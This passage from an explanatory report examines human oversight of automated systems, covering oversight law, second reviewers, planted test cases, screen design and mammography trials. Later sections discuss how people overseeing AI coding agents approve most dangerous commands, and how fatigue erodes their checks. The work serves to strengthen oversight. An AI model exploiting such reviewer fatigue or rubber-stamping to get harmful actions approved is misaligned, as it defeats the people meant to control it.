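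| California privacy regulations | Understanding, analysis, authority | None | Businesses already using such systems must comply from January 2027 |
| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Competence, training, authority, protection from punishment | "Sufficient human resources", with no number | Countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt it |

The Platform Work Directive, which covers companies such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, comes closest to a staffing rule. It also forbids these companies to dismiss or discipline reviewers for doing their job, which helps reviewers who fear the consequences of a needless stop.

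Under the GDPR and the British and Californian rules, meaningful human involvement exempts a decision from the strictest requirements. Organisations therefore have an incentive to claim it while spending as little as possible on a reviewer who passes the test. Someone who signs denials in batches without opening the files, as former Cigna employees described, should fail all three tests. A reviewer who opens each file for ten seconds is a harder case, and none of these laws sets a numerical standard that a court could apply.

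Where the law has a time requirement, it is usually a maximum. Since 2025, California has barred health insurers from refusing treatment as medically unnecessary unless a licensed clinician, not an AI system alone, makes the decision. Insurers generally have five working days to decide, or 72 hours in urgent cases. No provision sets a minimum time for the clinician's review.

### Do oversight requirements protect anyone?

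Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that such requirements can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they rely on oversight that people mostly can't provide. Reviewers follow bad advice and override good advice, and explaining the algorithm to them does not reliably help. A requirement for oversight then makes a faulty system look safe enough to use. When the system fails, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the reviewer, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

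Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to explain why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to produce evidence that the people overseeing it can do what the agency expects of them. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it.

Defenders of the newer laws can reply that Green's criticism applies more to a bare requirement for "a human in the loop" than to Article 26. An inspector can check whether reviewers had training, whether they could overturn a decision, and how many cases each one handled. Cigna's records showed how little time its doctors spent on claims, so an inspector with access to them could have told whether the doctors were reading the claims. A duty like Article 26's also puts responsibility on the employer, who controls the workload.

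Inspection is only as effective as the standard that inspectors apply. An inspector who finds that a screener read 130 slides in a day has found a violation, but one who finds that a reviewer handled 1,300 cases in a day has to argue about what "necessary support" means, probably against the company's lawyers. Records can also look fine when the work is poor. Operators at Peach Bottom slept on duty for at least five months before the NRC acted, even though it had inspectors stationed there.

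An audit of training and authority also doesn't address Green's deeper objection, that some systems produce outputs no person can judge. If a reviewer can't tell a good risk score from a bad one, more time and a lower caseload won't help, and the agency should decide from its evidence not to use the system.

For tasks that people can do, the smear rules offer a model that would not need a single limit for all kinds of case. Each laboratory measures how well a screener performs, uses the result to set that person's workload limit under a fixed ceiling, and keeps records that an inspector can read. AI law could require organisations to do the same, with ceilings only for the uses that regulators know well. Organisations would have to measure catch rates to set such limits, and many have never tried.

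## Does adding a second reviewer help?

Organisations often add a second reviewer after a serious miss, and the EU's AI Act normally requires one for remote face recognition. A second reviewer can help a lot, but only by catching items that the first misses. The gain shrinks if either reviewer takes less care because of the other.

### Two reviewers who each catch 70%

Suppose two reviewers each catch 70% of bad items, and either of them can stop an item. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 30% of 30%, or 9%, so together they catch 91%.

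Misses are usually related, though, because some bad items are hard for anyone to spot. An invoice that fools one clerk will probably fool the next. If q is each reviewer's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses, the share of bad items that both miss is

q² + r × q(1 − q).

The correlation is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both reviewers always miss the same items. If each reviewer misses 30% of items and the correlation is 0.5, the share both miss is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.195, so the pair catches about 80%. At a correlation of 1, the pair catches 70%, the same as one reviewer.

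Each reviewer may also check less carefully because somebody else is checking. The table shows what happens if this lowers their catch rates to 55%.

| Reviewers | Each catches | Correlation between misses | Together they catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 70% | – | 70% |
| Two | 70% | 0 | 91% |
| Two | 70% | 0.5 | 80.5% |
| Two, less careful | 55% | 0 | 79.8% |
| Two, less careful | 55% | 0.5 | 67.4% |

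In the last row, two people do slightly worse than one careful person. At a correlation of 0.5, this happens when each reviewer's catch rate falls below about 58%. If their misses are unrelated, the threshold is about 45%. Both reviewers have to become less careful for this to happen, because as long as the first still catches 70%, a careless second one can waste money but can't bring the pair below 70%.

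A second reviewer also adds false alarms. In the earlier example of 10,000 items, one reviewer wrongly stopped about 100 harmless ones, and two independent reviewers would wrongly stop about 200 if either could stop an item. That is still better than telling one reviewer to be more suspicious, because a single reviewer would have to stop about 650 harmless items to catch the same 91% of bad items. If the organisation stops an item only when both reviewers object, false alarms almost disappear, but two independent reviewers then catch only 49% of bad items.

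Double-checking also doubles the work. In the invoice office, 180 invoices arrive each day and a clerk can check 140 carefully. If a second clerk takes half the pile, the two catch 70% of the frauds. If both clerks instead check the same first 140 before the payment run, they catch 91% of the frauds in those and none in the last 40, or 71% overall. An overloaded office should therefore usually split the work before checking anything twice.

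A second reviewer who catches very little adds little, even if the two reviewers' misses are independent. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 dangerous commands, the correlation between the testers' misses and the classifier's was only about 0.09. But the testers stopped just six commands that the classifier had let through, so adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

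### Do people relax when someone else is checking?

Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen. They made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

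In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second person protects against automation bias. Forty-eight students flew a simulated aircraft alone and 96 flew in pairs. An automated aid signaled when to respond to gauges and points on a map, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and the gauges and map were always accurate.

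On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure. If the two members of a pair had each missed events independently at that average rate, the pair would have missed only about 0.6 of the six. The experiment was large enough to detect a gain of that size, but possibly not a smaller one.

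The events were easy to see. In a separate experiment that Skitka reports, students working alone without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of six such events, while students with an aid missed 2.44. Both members of a pair relied on the same aid, so they probably tended to overlook the same events.

However, the co-pilots were not full second reviewers, because they had 75 multiplication problems to work on while they watched and only the pilot could press the buttons. The result applies best to second checkers who are doing another job at the same time.

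Teaching students about the two kinds of error helped a little. They followed an average of 2.59 of the wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students given ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions had no effect.

Second checkers can also become less attentive without spending less time. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others received boards on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, then left out five defects. Students checking after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five, while those working alone found 4.2.

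The two groups spent about the same time on each board, uncovered about the same area with the mouse and reported similar effort. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people who followed the robot kept looking but took in less of what they saw. If so, a manager would not notice the problem by monitoring review times. The evidence for the difference in defects found is fairly weak. It rests on five defects per person, and the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.06.

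The robot and student together still did far better than either alone. The robot missed 5 of the 96 defects in the session, and a student checking its work would have reduced that to about 1.7. Students working alone missed 19. Reduced attention made the second check less valuable, but the check would still have caught about two-thirds of the defects the robot missed.

A second checker's effort seems to depend on how reliable the first checker is. Cymek and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked chemical products one after the other. When the first checker was almost perfect, the second checked less and less often and missed more defects than people who worked alone. But *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* notes that earlier studies found no loafing with a moderately reliable partner, and that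 people may even work harder to make up for a poor one. Second checkers are therefore most likely to relax when the first checker has left few defects to find.

### A dose of 38½ pills

In 2013, a hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ antibiotic pills instead of one. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse had all let the dose pass. Robert Wachter, a UCSF doctor, interviewed the staff involved and told the story in his book *The Digital Doctor*.

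The error arose from a correction. *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015) reports that the pharmacist asked the doctor to change the original order to 160 milligrams, or one pill. The doctor typed 160, but the computer kept the previous order's unit, milligrams per kilogram of body weight. It multiplied 160 by the boy's weight, so the order was for 38½ pills instead of one.

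| Person | What they saw | Why they let it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | The number 160, as intended, and a dose alert | The number looked right, and most alerts didn't matter |
| Pharmacist | The corrected order and a dose alert | The order had the expected number and came from a trusted doctor |
| Nurse | A large pile of pills, and a bar code scan that matched the order | A doctor and a pharmacist had approved it, and the scanner confirmed it |
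| Patient | Half a cup of pills | His mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before his procedure |

The pharmacist shared a cramped room with three others and got alerts about nearly every drug, conditions likely to cause alert fatigue. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015) reports Wachter's explanation that the staff saw what they expected to see. They checked the number, which was correct, but didn't notice that the unit was wrong.

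A robot then packed the pills. Wachter said in Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015) that a technician used to pour them from a jar and would probably have stopped halfway to ask what was going on. The hospital removed this check when it bought the robot, because nobody had thought of the technician as a reviewer.

The nurse noticed something was odd. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she was working on an unfamiliar ward and thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead, she scanned the first pill, and the system confirmed the dose. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, then gave him the pills. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

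The order passed through several checks that were separate on paper, but most of them relied on the same faulty record. The scanner checked only whether the pills matched the order, and the order was wrong. Only the nurse had different evidence, the pile of pills in front of her, but she trusted the earlier approvals more. That would have made some sense if the doctor and the pharmacist had each worked out the dose independently, but both had looked at the same number and dismissed a warning.

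This is one extreme case, so it can't show how often such a chain fails. Pharmacists and nurses stop wrong doses every day, but books are rarely written about those cases. Wachter himself believes that computers have made hospital care safer overall.

### Two radiologists, or one and an AI

Breast screening provides better evidence that a second reviewer can help. European guidelines recommend that two people read each mammogram (*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*). In Germany, two radiologists read the images independently, and a conference may settle the result (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Taylor and Potts (2008) combined studies comparing double with single reading. When programmes had a way to settle disagreements, double reading found about 8% more cancers and recalled about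 6% fewer women for further tests.

The 8% gain is much smaller than it would be if the two radiologists' misses were unrelated. In that case, if each caught 70% of cancers, the second would increase the number found by 30%. But some cancers are nearly invisible on a mammogram, so both radiologists miss them. Germany's programme detected about 70–72% of cancers despite double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

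Double reading also needs a lot of radiologists, who are in short supply. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether AI could reduce the number of readings. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

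Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. The table also includes the trial's earlier findings on detection and workload, from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues.

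| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings, about 1.2 per woman instead of 2.1, and found 29% more cancers without raising more false alarms. The 12% fall in interval cancers could be chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. But the result met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported reading was at most 20% worse on this measure.

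The increase in cancers found is harder to interpret. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared as interval cancers. Doctors may otherwise have found many of the rest at a later screening, so finding them sooner could help. Some may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm. *Screening performance and characteristics* reports 68 in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, in the AI group and 45 in the other group. About half of that increase was high-grade, the more worrying kind. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, describes finding the extra cancers as a genuine benefit because most were small and invasive.

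The results were probably good partly because the software and radiologists miss different cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the version used in MASAI on past examinations. That version gave the highest risk score to 87% of the cancers that screening had found and to 45% of the interval cancers, which screening had not found. From the scores, the hospital could also tell where a second radiologist was most likely to be useful.

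MASAI had no group with one radiologist and no AI, so it can't show how much the second radiologist contributed. It also tested only one AI product, in one country's screening programme. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* cautions that the results may not apply to other products or to radiologists with different levels of experience. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a British trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites is testing whether software can replace the second reader. The Royal College of Radiologists warns in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that the technology won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

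### Setting up a useful second check

Giving the second reviewer separate evidence makes the two reviewers less likely to miss the same errors. A second clerk who looks at the same fraudulent invoice on the same screen will often make the same mistake as the first, but one who calls the supplier on a number already on file has a good chance of discovering the fraud. UCSF also had separate evidence, since Wachter says everybody knew the boy's usual dose was one pill twice a day. Checking the new order against that dose would have exposed the error, which scanning the pills could not do.

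The second reviewer should usually decide before seeing the first verdict. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another mammography trial, in which two radiologists read the images without seeing the AI's result. Any image the AI scored above a set level went to a conference, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than ordinary double reading. But it takes more work, because nobody can skip an image that someone else has cleared. Hiding the first result isn't always essential, since radiologists in MASAI could see the AI's marks and still did well. But wrong suggestions made radiologists less accurate in the 2023 experiment described earlier, so showing the marks is safer when the AI is known to be reliable on that kind of case.

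Reviewers who can't see a colleague's verdict still know that the colleague is checking, so they may still relax. Individual feedback should help. Cymek and colleagues point out that loafing is more common when nobody can tell who contributed what. In a simulator study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, those who felt personally accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. However, telling pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect, and those who felt accountable may have been more careful people to begin with. Feedback on actual misses is more concrete than a reminder of responsibility, but these experiments did not test it.

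An organisation can give such feedback only if it records each reviewer's verdict separately, before any discussion. When a bad item is discovered, it can tell both reviewers what each decided. Breast screening programmes can do this when an interval cancer appears, though the answer may come two years late. An office that never finds out which invoices were fraudulent would need to create some cases with known answers.

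## Do planted tests and better screens keep reviewers attentive?

A planted test case is a known bad item that an organisation mixes in with real items to see whether the reviewer catches it. Because the organisation already knows the right answer, it can measure the reviewer's catch rate without waiting for real misses to surface. The tests may also keep reviewers attentive, because reviewers see bad items more often and can learn immediately when they have missed one.

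### Fictional guns in real bags

Many countries require airports to plant tests in the X-ray images of passengers' bags, using a system called threat image projection. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe how it works in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* The system picks a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb and merges it with the image of a real bag, adjusting the colours for the materials that overlap. The screener then judges the bag as usual. A message shows whether the screener caught the planted threat, and the system adds the result to that screener's record. At many airports under EU rules, screeners whose catch rate falls below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

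At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of planted threat images. This measures how well they read images, not how secure the checkpoint is. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons and explosives through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those attempts also tested body scanners and physical searches, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But a good score on planted images doesn't rule out failures elsewhere at the checkpoint.

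### Do the tests improve detection?

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets in 2007, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection. In the experiment, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes it, participants searched 1,000 simulated bags without feedback, and 2% of the bags contained a target. Ten bursts of 40 bags, with targets in half the bags, were interspersed among them. Participants' miss rate was then no higher for rare targets than for common ones.

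They also raised more false alarms, and d′ hardly changed, so the bursts mainly made them more willing to report a target. In later experiments with airport screeners and with specialists who examine cervical smears, d′ improved as well. But the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images, and the 2007 design used 400 test images for every 1,000 real ones.

An alternative is to scatter the tests through the work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among Ls. Spreading 50 planted displays with feedback among 250 real ones increased detection of the real targets about as much as a single burst did, and false alarms stayed rare.

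When researchers planted only Ts or only Os, students searching for both letters got better at finding the planted one but not the other. Eye tracking showed that students looked at about as many letters as before but looked sooner at those resembling the target they had met most often in the tests, which may explain the difference. Similarly, a clerk whose planted invoices all have changed bank accounts may get better at spotting changed accounts without noticing more duplicate invoices.

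In the last of the four experiments, detection rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. Planted tests helped even without feedback, apparently because they made targets seem more common. Becker and colleagues recommend giving feedback, which seemed to help most with the kind of target that students rarely saw in the tests.

However, feedback on every item may do harm. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people more reluctant to report a target, and this effect was considerably larger in studies that gave feedback after each item than in studies that gave none. When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which probably teaches people to expect nothing. The analysis compares different studies, so other differences between them may have contributed, but it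 still gives some reason to limit immediate feedback to the planted cases.

The laboratory results may overstate what a workplace could achieve, because the researchers planted so many tests. In the letter T experiment, targets were present in 10% of the real displays, and the planted ones raised that to 25%. Suppose one in a thousand invoices is fraudulent in the invoice office, where 180 arrive each day. Planting one bad invoice a day would raise the share of bad invoices from 0.1% to about 0.65%. The clerk would encounter one about once a day instead of about once a week, but they would still be rare.

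The field evidence is thin. Becker and colleagues cite research that found better threat detection at airports that had adopted the projection system than at those without it, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But airports that adopt a system early may differ from others in many ways that could also explain the difference in detection. Performance data are also often secret, so outsiders can't easily check how much the tests help.

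Planted cases can help in a different way, by making careful checking worth the effort. In the earlier example, the AI was wrong one time in a thousand and a check took effort worth 20 cents, so the employer had to pay a $200 bonus on almost every item to make checking worthwhile. Suppose the employer instead plants an error in one item in a hundred and pays $20 for each one caught. Checking is then worthwhile, and the bonuses average at most 20 cents an item, however good the AI becomes. This works only if reviewers can't tell the planted errors from real work.

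### Can reviewers spot the tests?

Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 planted images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible fault or showed an unrealistic situation. For example, a gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. These problems affected 65% of images with the threat projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with it projected onto a bag.

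These screeners knew that every image contained a planted threat and had just spent an hour learning which faults to look for, so they would probably notice fewer faults at work. But a screener who does notice them may start looking for faults instead of weapons, which would make the recorded catch rate too high.

Reviewers can also learn to recognise the tests. Each stored threat appeared about 376 times in a year at that airport, so experienced screeners have probably seen some of them before. An organisation can make this harder by adding new cases regularly and basing them on real incidents. For the invoice clerk, it could copy last year's frauds and change the suppliers and amounts.

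The tests take time from real work, although less than the laboratory designs suggest. One planted invoice a day would take three of the clerk's 420 minutes. A bigger practical problem is making sure a missed test does no damage. Airports show the fake threat only on the screen, and in its experiment with dangerous commands, Anthropic changed only the text of a permission prompt. A planted invoice needs a similar safeguard, such as an account the bank will never pay. A hospital that planted a dangerous drug order would need a very reliable way to withdraw it before it reached a patient.

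Chen and Howe tested whether planted cases could replace a second reader in breast screening. In their laboratory version, one person examined each image instead of two, and part of the time saved was spent on planted targets. Targets appeared in 44% of the images each person saw, compared with 4% under double reading. In a first experiment, with letters, people using planted cases probably caught more targets but probably also raised more false alarms. In a second, with shapes more like tumours, they again caught more targets and raised more false alarms, and their ability to distinguish targets from other shapes (d′) was about the same as under double reading.

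Each method had at most seven pairs of initial readers, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. People who received planted cases also took longer to clear a letter image (22.8 seconds instead of 13.5), so the saving in working time was smaller than expected from the number of images. Chen and Howe advised against trying the method in a clinic.

### How many tests does a measurement need?

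Even if planted cases don't make reviewers more attentive, they can show how attentive reviewers are. To know a catch rate p to within w in either direction, with 95% confidence, an organisation needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

planted cases. For a catch rate near 70% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.01, or about 80.

| Planted cases | Margin of error at a 70% catch rate | Time needed at one per working day |
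|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 points | 1 month |
| 40 | 14 points | 2 months |
| 80 | 10 points | 4 months |
| 320 | 5 points | 16 months |

Detecting a change in a catch rate takes more tests than roughly estimating the rate. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 70% to 60%, an organisation needs about 350 tests before the change and 350 after it. Pooling reviewers' results is faster. Ten clerks with one test a day each produce 80 results in eight working days, which is enough to estimate the team's catch rate roughly, but each clerk's eight results give little information about that clerk's own rate.

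Employers should therefore be slow to punish people for a bad month. Suppose an employer gives each reviewer 20 tests a month and sends anyone who scores below 70% to extra training. A reviewer who catches 80% of bad items on average has about a 9% chance of scoring below 70% in any given month, and about a two-in-three chance of doing so at least once in a year.

Because planted tests take so long to produce enough results, managers may prefer figures they already have. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, review times that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex, and reviewers who disagree with the agent less and less often. These patterns are weaker evidence than a planted test because each has an innocent explanation, such as reviewers getting faster with practice or the agent improving. The circuit-board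 experiment by Cymek and colleagues suggested that steady review times don't prove attention either.

Reviewers can also manipulate these figures by leaving an item open while they do something else or by rejecting a few harmless ones. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance that employers could later use to judge performance. Review times and override rates are most useful as a first signal that is easy to collect. If they change suddenly, the organisation can plant more tests to find out why.

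### Redesigning the screen

Several plausible changes to the screen have failed to help people find rare targets. Becker and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers used an eye tracker to show people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, but their searches did not become more thorough. In another experiment, people had to pick the item that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was present. This removed the low-prevalence effect, but people had to pick something in every image. When other researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect returned.

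When the reviewer is checking a machine, a designer can also decide when to show its answer. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), the experiment described earlier, measured how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence an expert. Radiologists assigned each mammogram to a standard category, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made 12 of the 50 suggestions wrong.

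| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Neighbouring categories can be hard to tell apart, so many of these mistakes were not missed cancers. The study had no readings without suggestions, and the images with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much harm the wrong suggestions did.

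Language models can influence doctors in the same way. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases and let them consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. All had completed at least 20 hours of training in using AI. Doctors who received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who received unaltered advice.

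One remedy is to ask for the reviewer's own judgement first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other "cognitive forcing" designs, which make it harder to accept an answer without thinking. They asked 199 people online which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Others had to request the suggestion or wait for it.

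When the results for these designs were combined, people using them followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion immediately with an explanation or a confidence level, but they still followed some. The designs that reduced over-reliance most helped mainly people who enjoy thinking hard. They were also the least popular, so a company that lets its staff choose their own screens may lose the benefit.

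Answering first also makes reviewers do much of the work the AI was supposed to save them. That may be reasonable for a radiologist who would read the image anyway, but it would make little sense for a programmer to write out each command before seeing the agent's version. A programmer could instead say which files should be deleted, then compare that with the command.

### Why explanations often fail

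Having the AI explain its answer may not help the reviewer find flaws in it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested explanations with people who judged reviews of beer and books or answered law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the combined performance of person and AI.

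*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) similarly found, in an experiment with 308 people, that a model's explanations increased reliance on both its correct and incorrect answers. But people relied less on incorrect answers when the model also provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

The difference may be how much work an explanation saves. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) tested people solving mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. A fluent paragraph about why an invoice is probably genuine doesn't make checking easier, because the clerk would have to investigate each statement. Showing the new bank account number beside the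 old one would let the clerk see the change in a second.

This also suggests that reviewers need help deciding where to look. In Faas and colleagues' grading workshops, participants found it more satisfying to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline answers than to check all 82 answers in turn. The workshops didn't measure whether participants found more errors this way.

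### Going back to manual work

Another approach is to switch off the automation for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, using the same kind of flight simulator as the 1993 complacency experiment. During the first 40 minutes, participants noticed few of the engine faults that the automation missed.

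One group then monitored the gauges by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed. In the remaining 40 minutes, this group noticed significantly more of the automation's failures than people who had used it throughout. Returning only the poor performers to manual work also helped.

The invoice office could copy this by turning off its fraud software for an hour each day. The experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts beyond one session, or whether people get used to the routine. Reviewers may also catch less fraud in that hour than the software would have.

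Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose something similar for submarine crews who oversee an AI that handles cyber-security alerts. The system would regularly send the operator some alerts it could have dealt with alone, to keep the operator's judgement in practice. They have not yet tested it.

### Buttons that prove only that someone pressed them

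Railways have long used a simpler way to check that a driver is alert. In many trains, the driver has to press a button or pedal at intervals, or an alarm sounds and the brakes come on. This protects passengers if the driver collapses. But the correct response is the same whatever is on the track, so a driver can learn to do it by habit while thinking about something else. Britain's older warning system has a similar weakness, because the same horn sounds for a caution signal and a stop signal. In busy traffic, a driver may cancel the horn dozens of times on one journey without needing to stop.

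A device that needs only steady pressure can fail to detect even an unconscious driver. In 2003 a train derailed near Waterfall, Australia, killing seven people. The official inquiry concluded that the driver had probably had a heart attack, and that the weight of his legs had held down the pedal that was meant to stop the train when released.

A permission prompt has the same flaw as the button when the answer is nearly always "yes". A better check requires an answer that depends on what is on the screen. For example, a prompt could ask the user to type the name of the database that a command will delete, though the user could still copy the name without considering whether it is the right one. A planted dangerous command is a stronger test, because the usual "yes" is wrong.

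### Which measures have researchers tested on AI agents?

Mitchell and colleagues combine many of these ideas in their proposals for people who oversee AI agents. They want companies to enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and divide long-running work into shifts. They would also separate the overseer from anyone who benefits from approving the agent's output. They propose deliberate friction, such as having overseers record their own view before seeing the agent's, and answer questions like "what evidence would change your mind?" before a high-stakes approval.

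Theirs is a position paper, and they call for experiments to evaluate the proposals. Most of the existing evidence comes from other fields.

| Measure | Evidence from other fields | Evidence from AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks and rotation | Mackworth's watchers recovered after rest; airport screeners felt less distress but caught no more | Testers stopped fewer commands late in long sessions; no known test of breaks |
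| Shifts | Shorter shifts for doctors reduced errors in one trial and increased them in another | No known test |
| Separate overseer | Uber's second test-car employee, a single case | No known test |
| Own judgement first | Less over-reliance in the meal experiment | No known test |
| Approval before risky actions | Adding "Verify" to instructions had no effect on students in a flight simulator | Testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands |
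| Planted errors with feedback | Better detection in laboratory searches | Programmers fixed more silent defects after seeing their results |
| Regular work without AI | Better monitoring in a flight simulator | No known test |

The most encouraging result is that the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study improved after seeing how their first programs had performed. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but the result suggests that feedback on specific mistakes can help people who supervise coding agents.

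Breaks and rotation can do only so much, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. But Mitchell and colleagues argue that breaks, rotation and separate roles still work after an overseer's judgement has declined, because they don't depend on the overseer noticing the decline. For example, a fixed break takes place even when a programmer is tired enough to click past a question about evidence.

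Having one person assign the task and another oversee the agent would remove the conflict between wanting the task finished and having to check it. But a separate overseer costs more and has to learn enough about the task to judge the agent's actions. In the branch-deletion example, a colleague would know even less than the user about which branches people still needed.

Friction also takes up a lot of time when an agent asks often. An extra 15 seconds on each of 200 prompts a day would add 50 minutes, and users would probably learn to get through the new step as automatically as the old one. With five prompts a day, the same delay would add little more than a minute.

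## What should reach a human, and what should happen if nobody answers?

Each harmless item that reaches a reviewer takes time and attention that a bad one may need. Sending reviewers fewer items can therefore make a system safer, as long as the sorting doesn't let too many bad items through unseen.

### A model of an overloaded reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a person who approves the actions of a coding agent. An automated guard gives each action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions run and sends the rest to the reviewer. Turan tried this on 125 actions and had labelled 83 of them as dangerous enough to need approval or a block. After ℓ reviews, the simulated reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

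r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches everything in the first 25 reviews, then gets two percentage points worse with each further one. From the 65th review on, this reviewer catches only one dangerous action in five.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard lets it run or because a tired reviewer approves it. Sending more actions to the reviewer reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second.

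| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Leaving out fatigue changes the answer. When Turan assumed a perfect reviewer and treated a missed catastrophe as 50 times as bad as a needless request, the best policy was to send the reviewer almost everything.

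This is a simulation. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and says the result follows directly from that assumption. If reviewers got only slightly worse with each item, sending them everything could still be best. The percentages also don't apply to ordinary work, because two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous and the simulated reviewer starts out perfect. By contrast, Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

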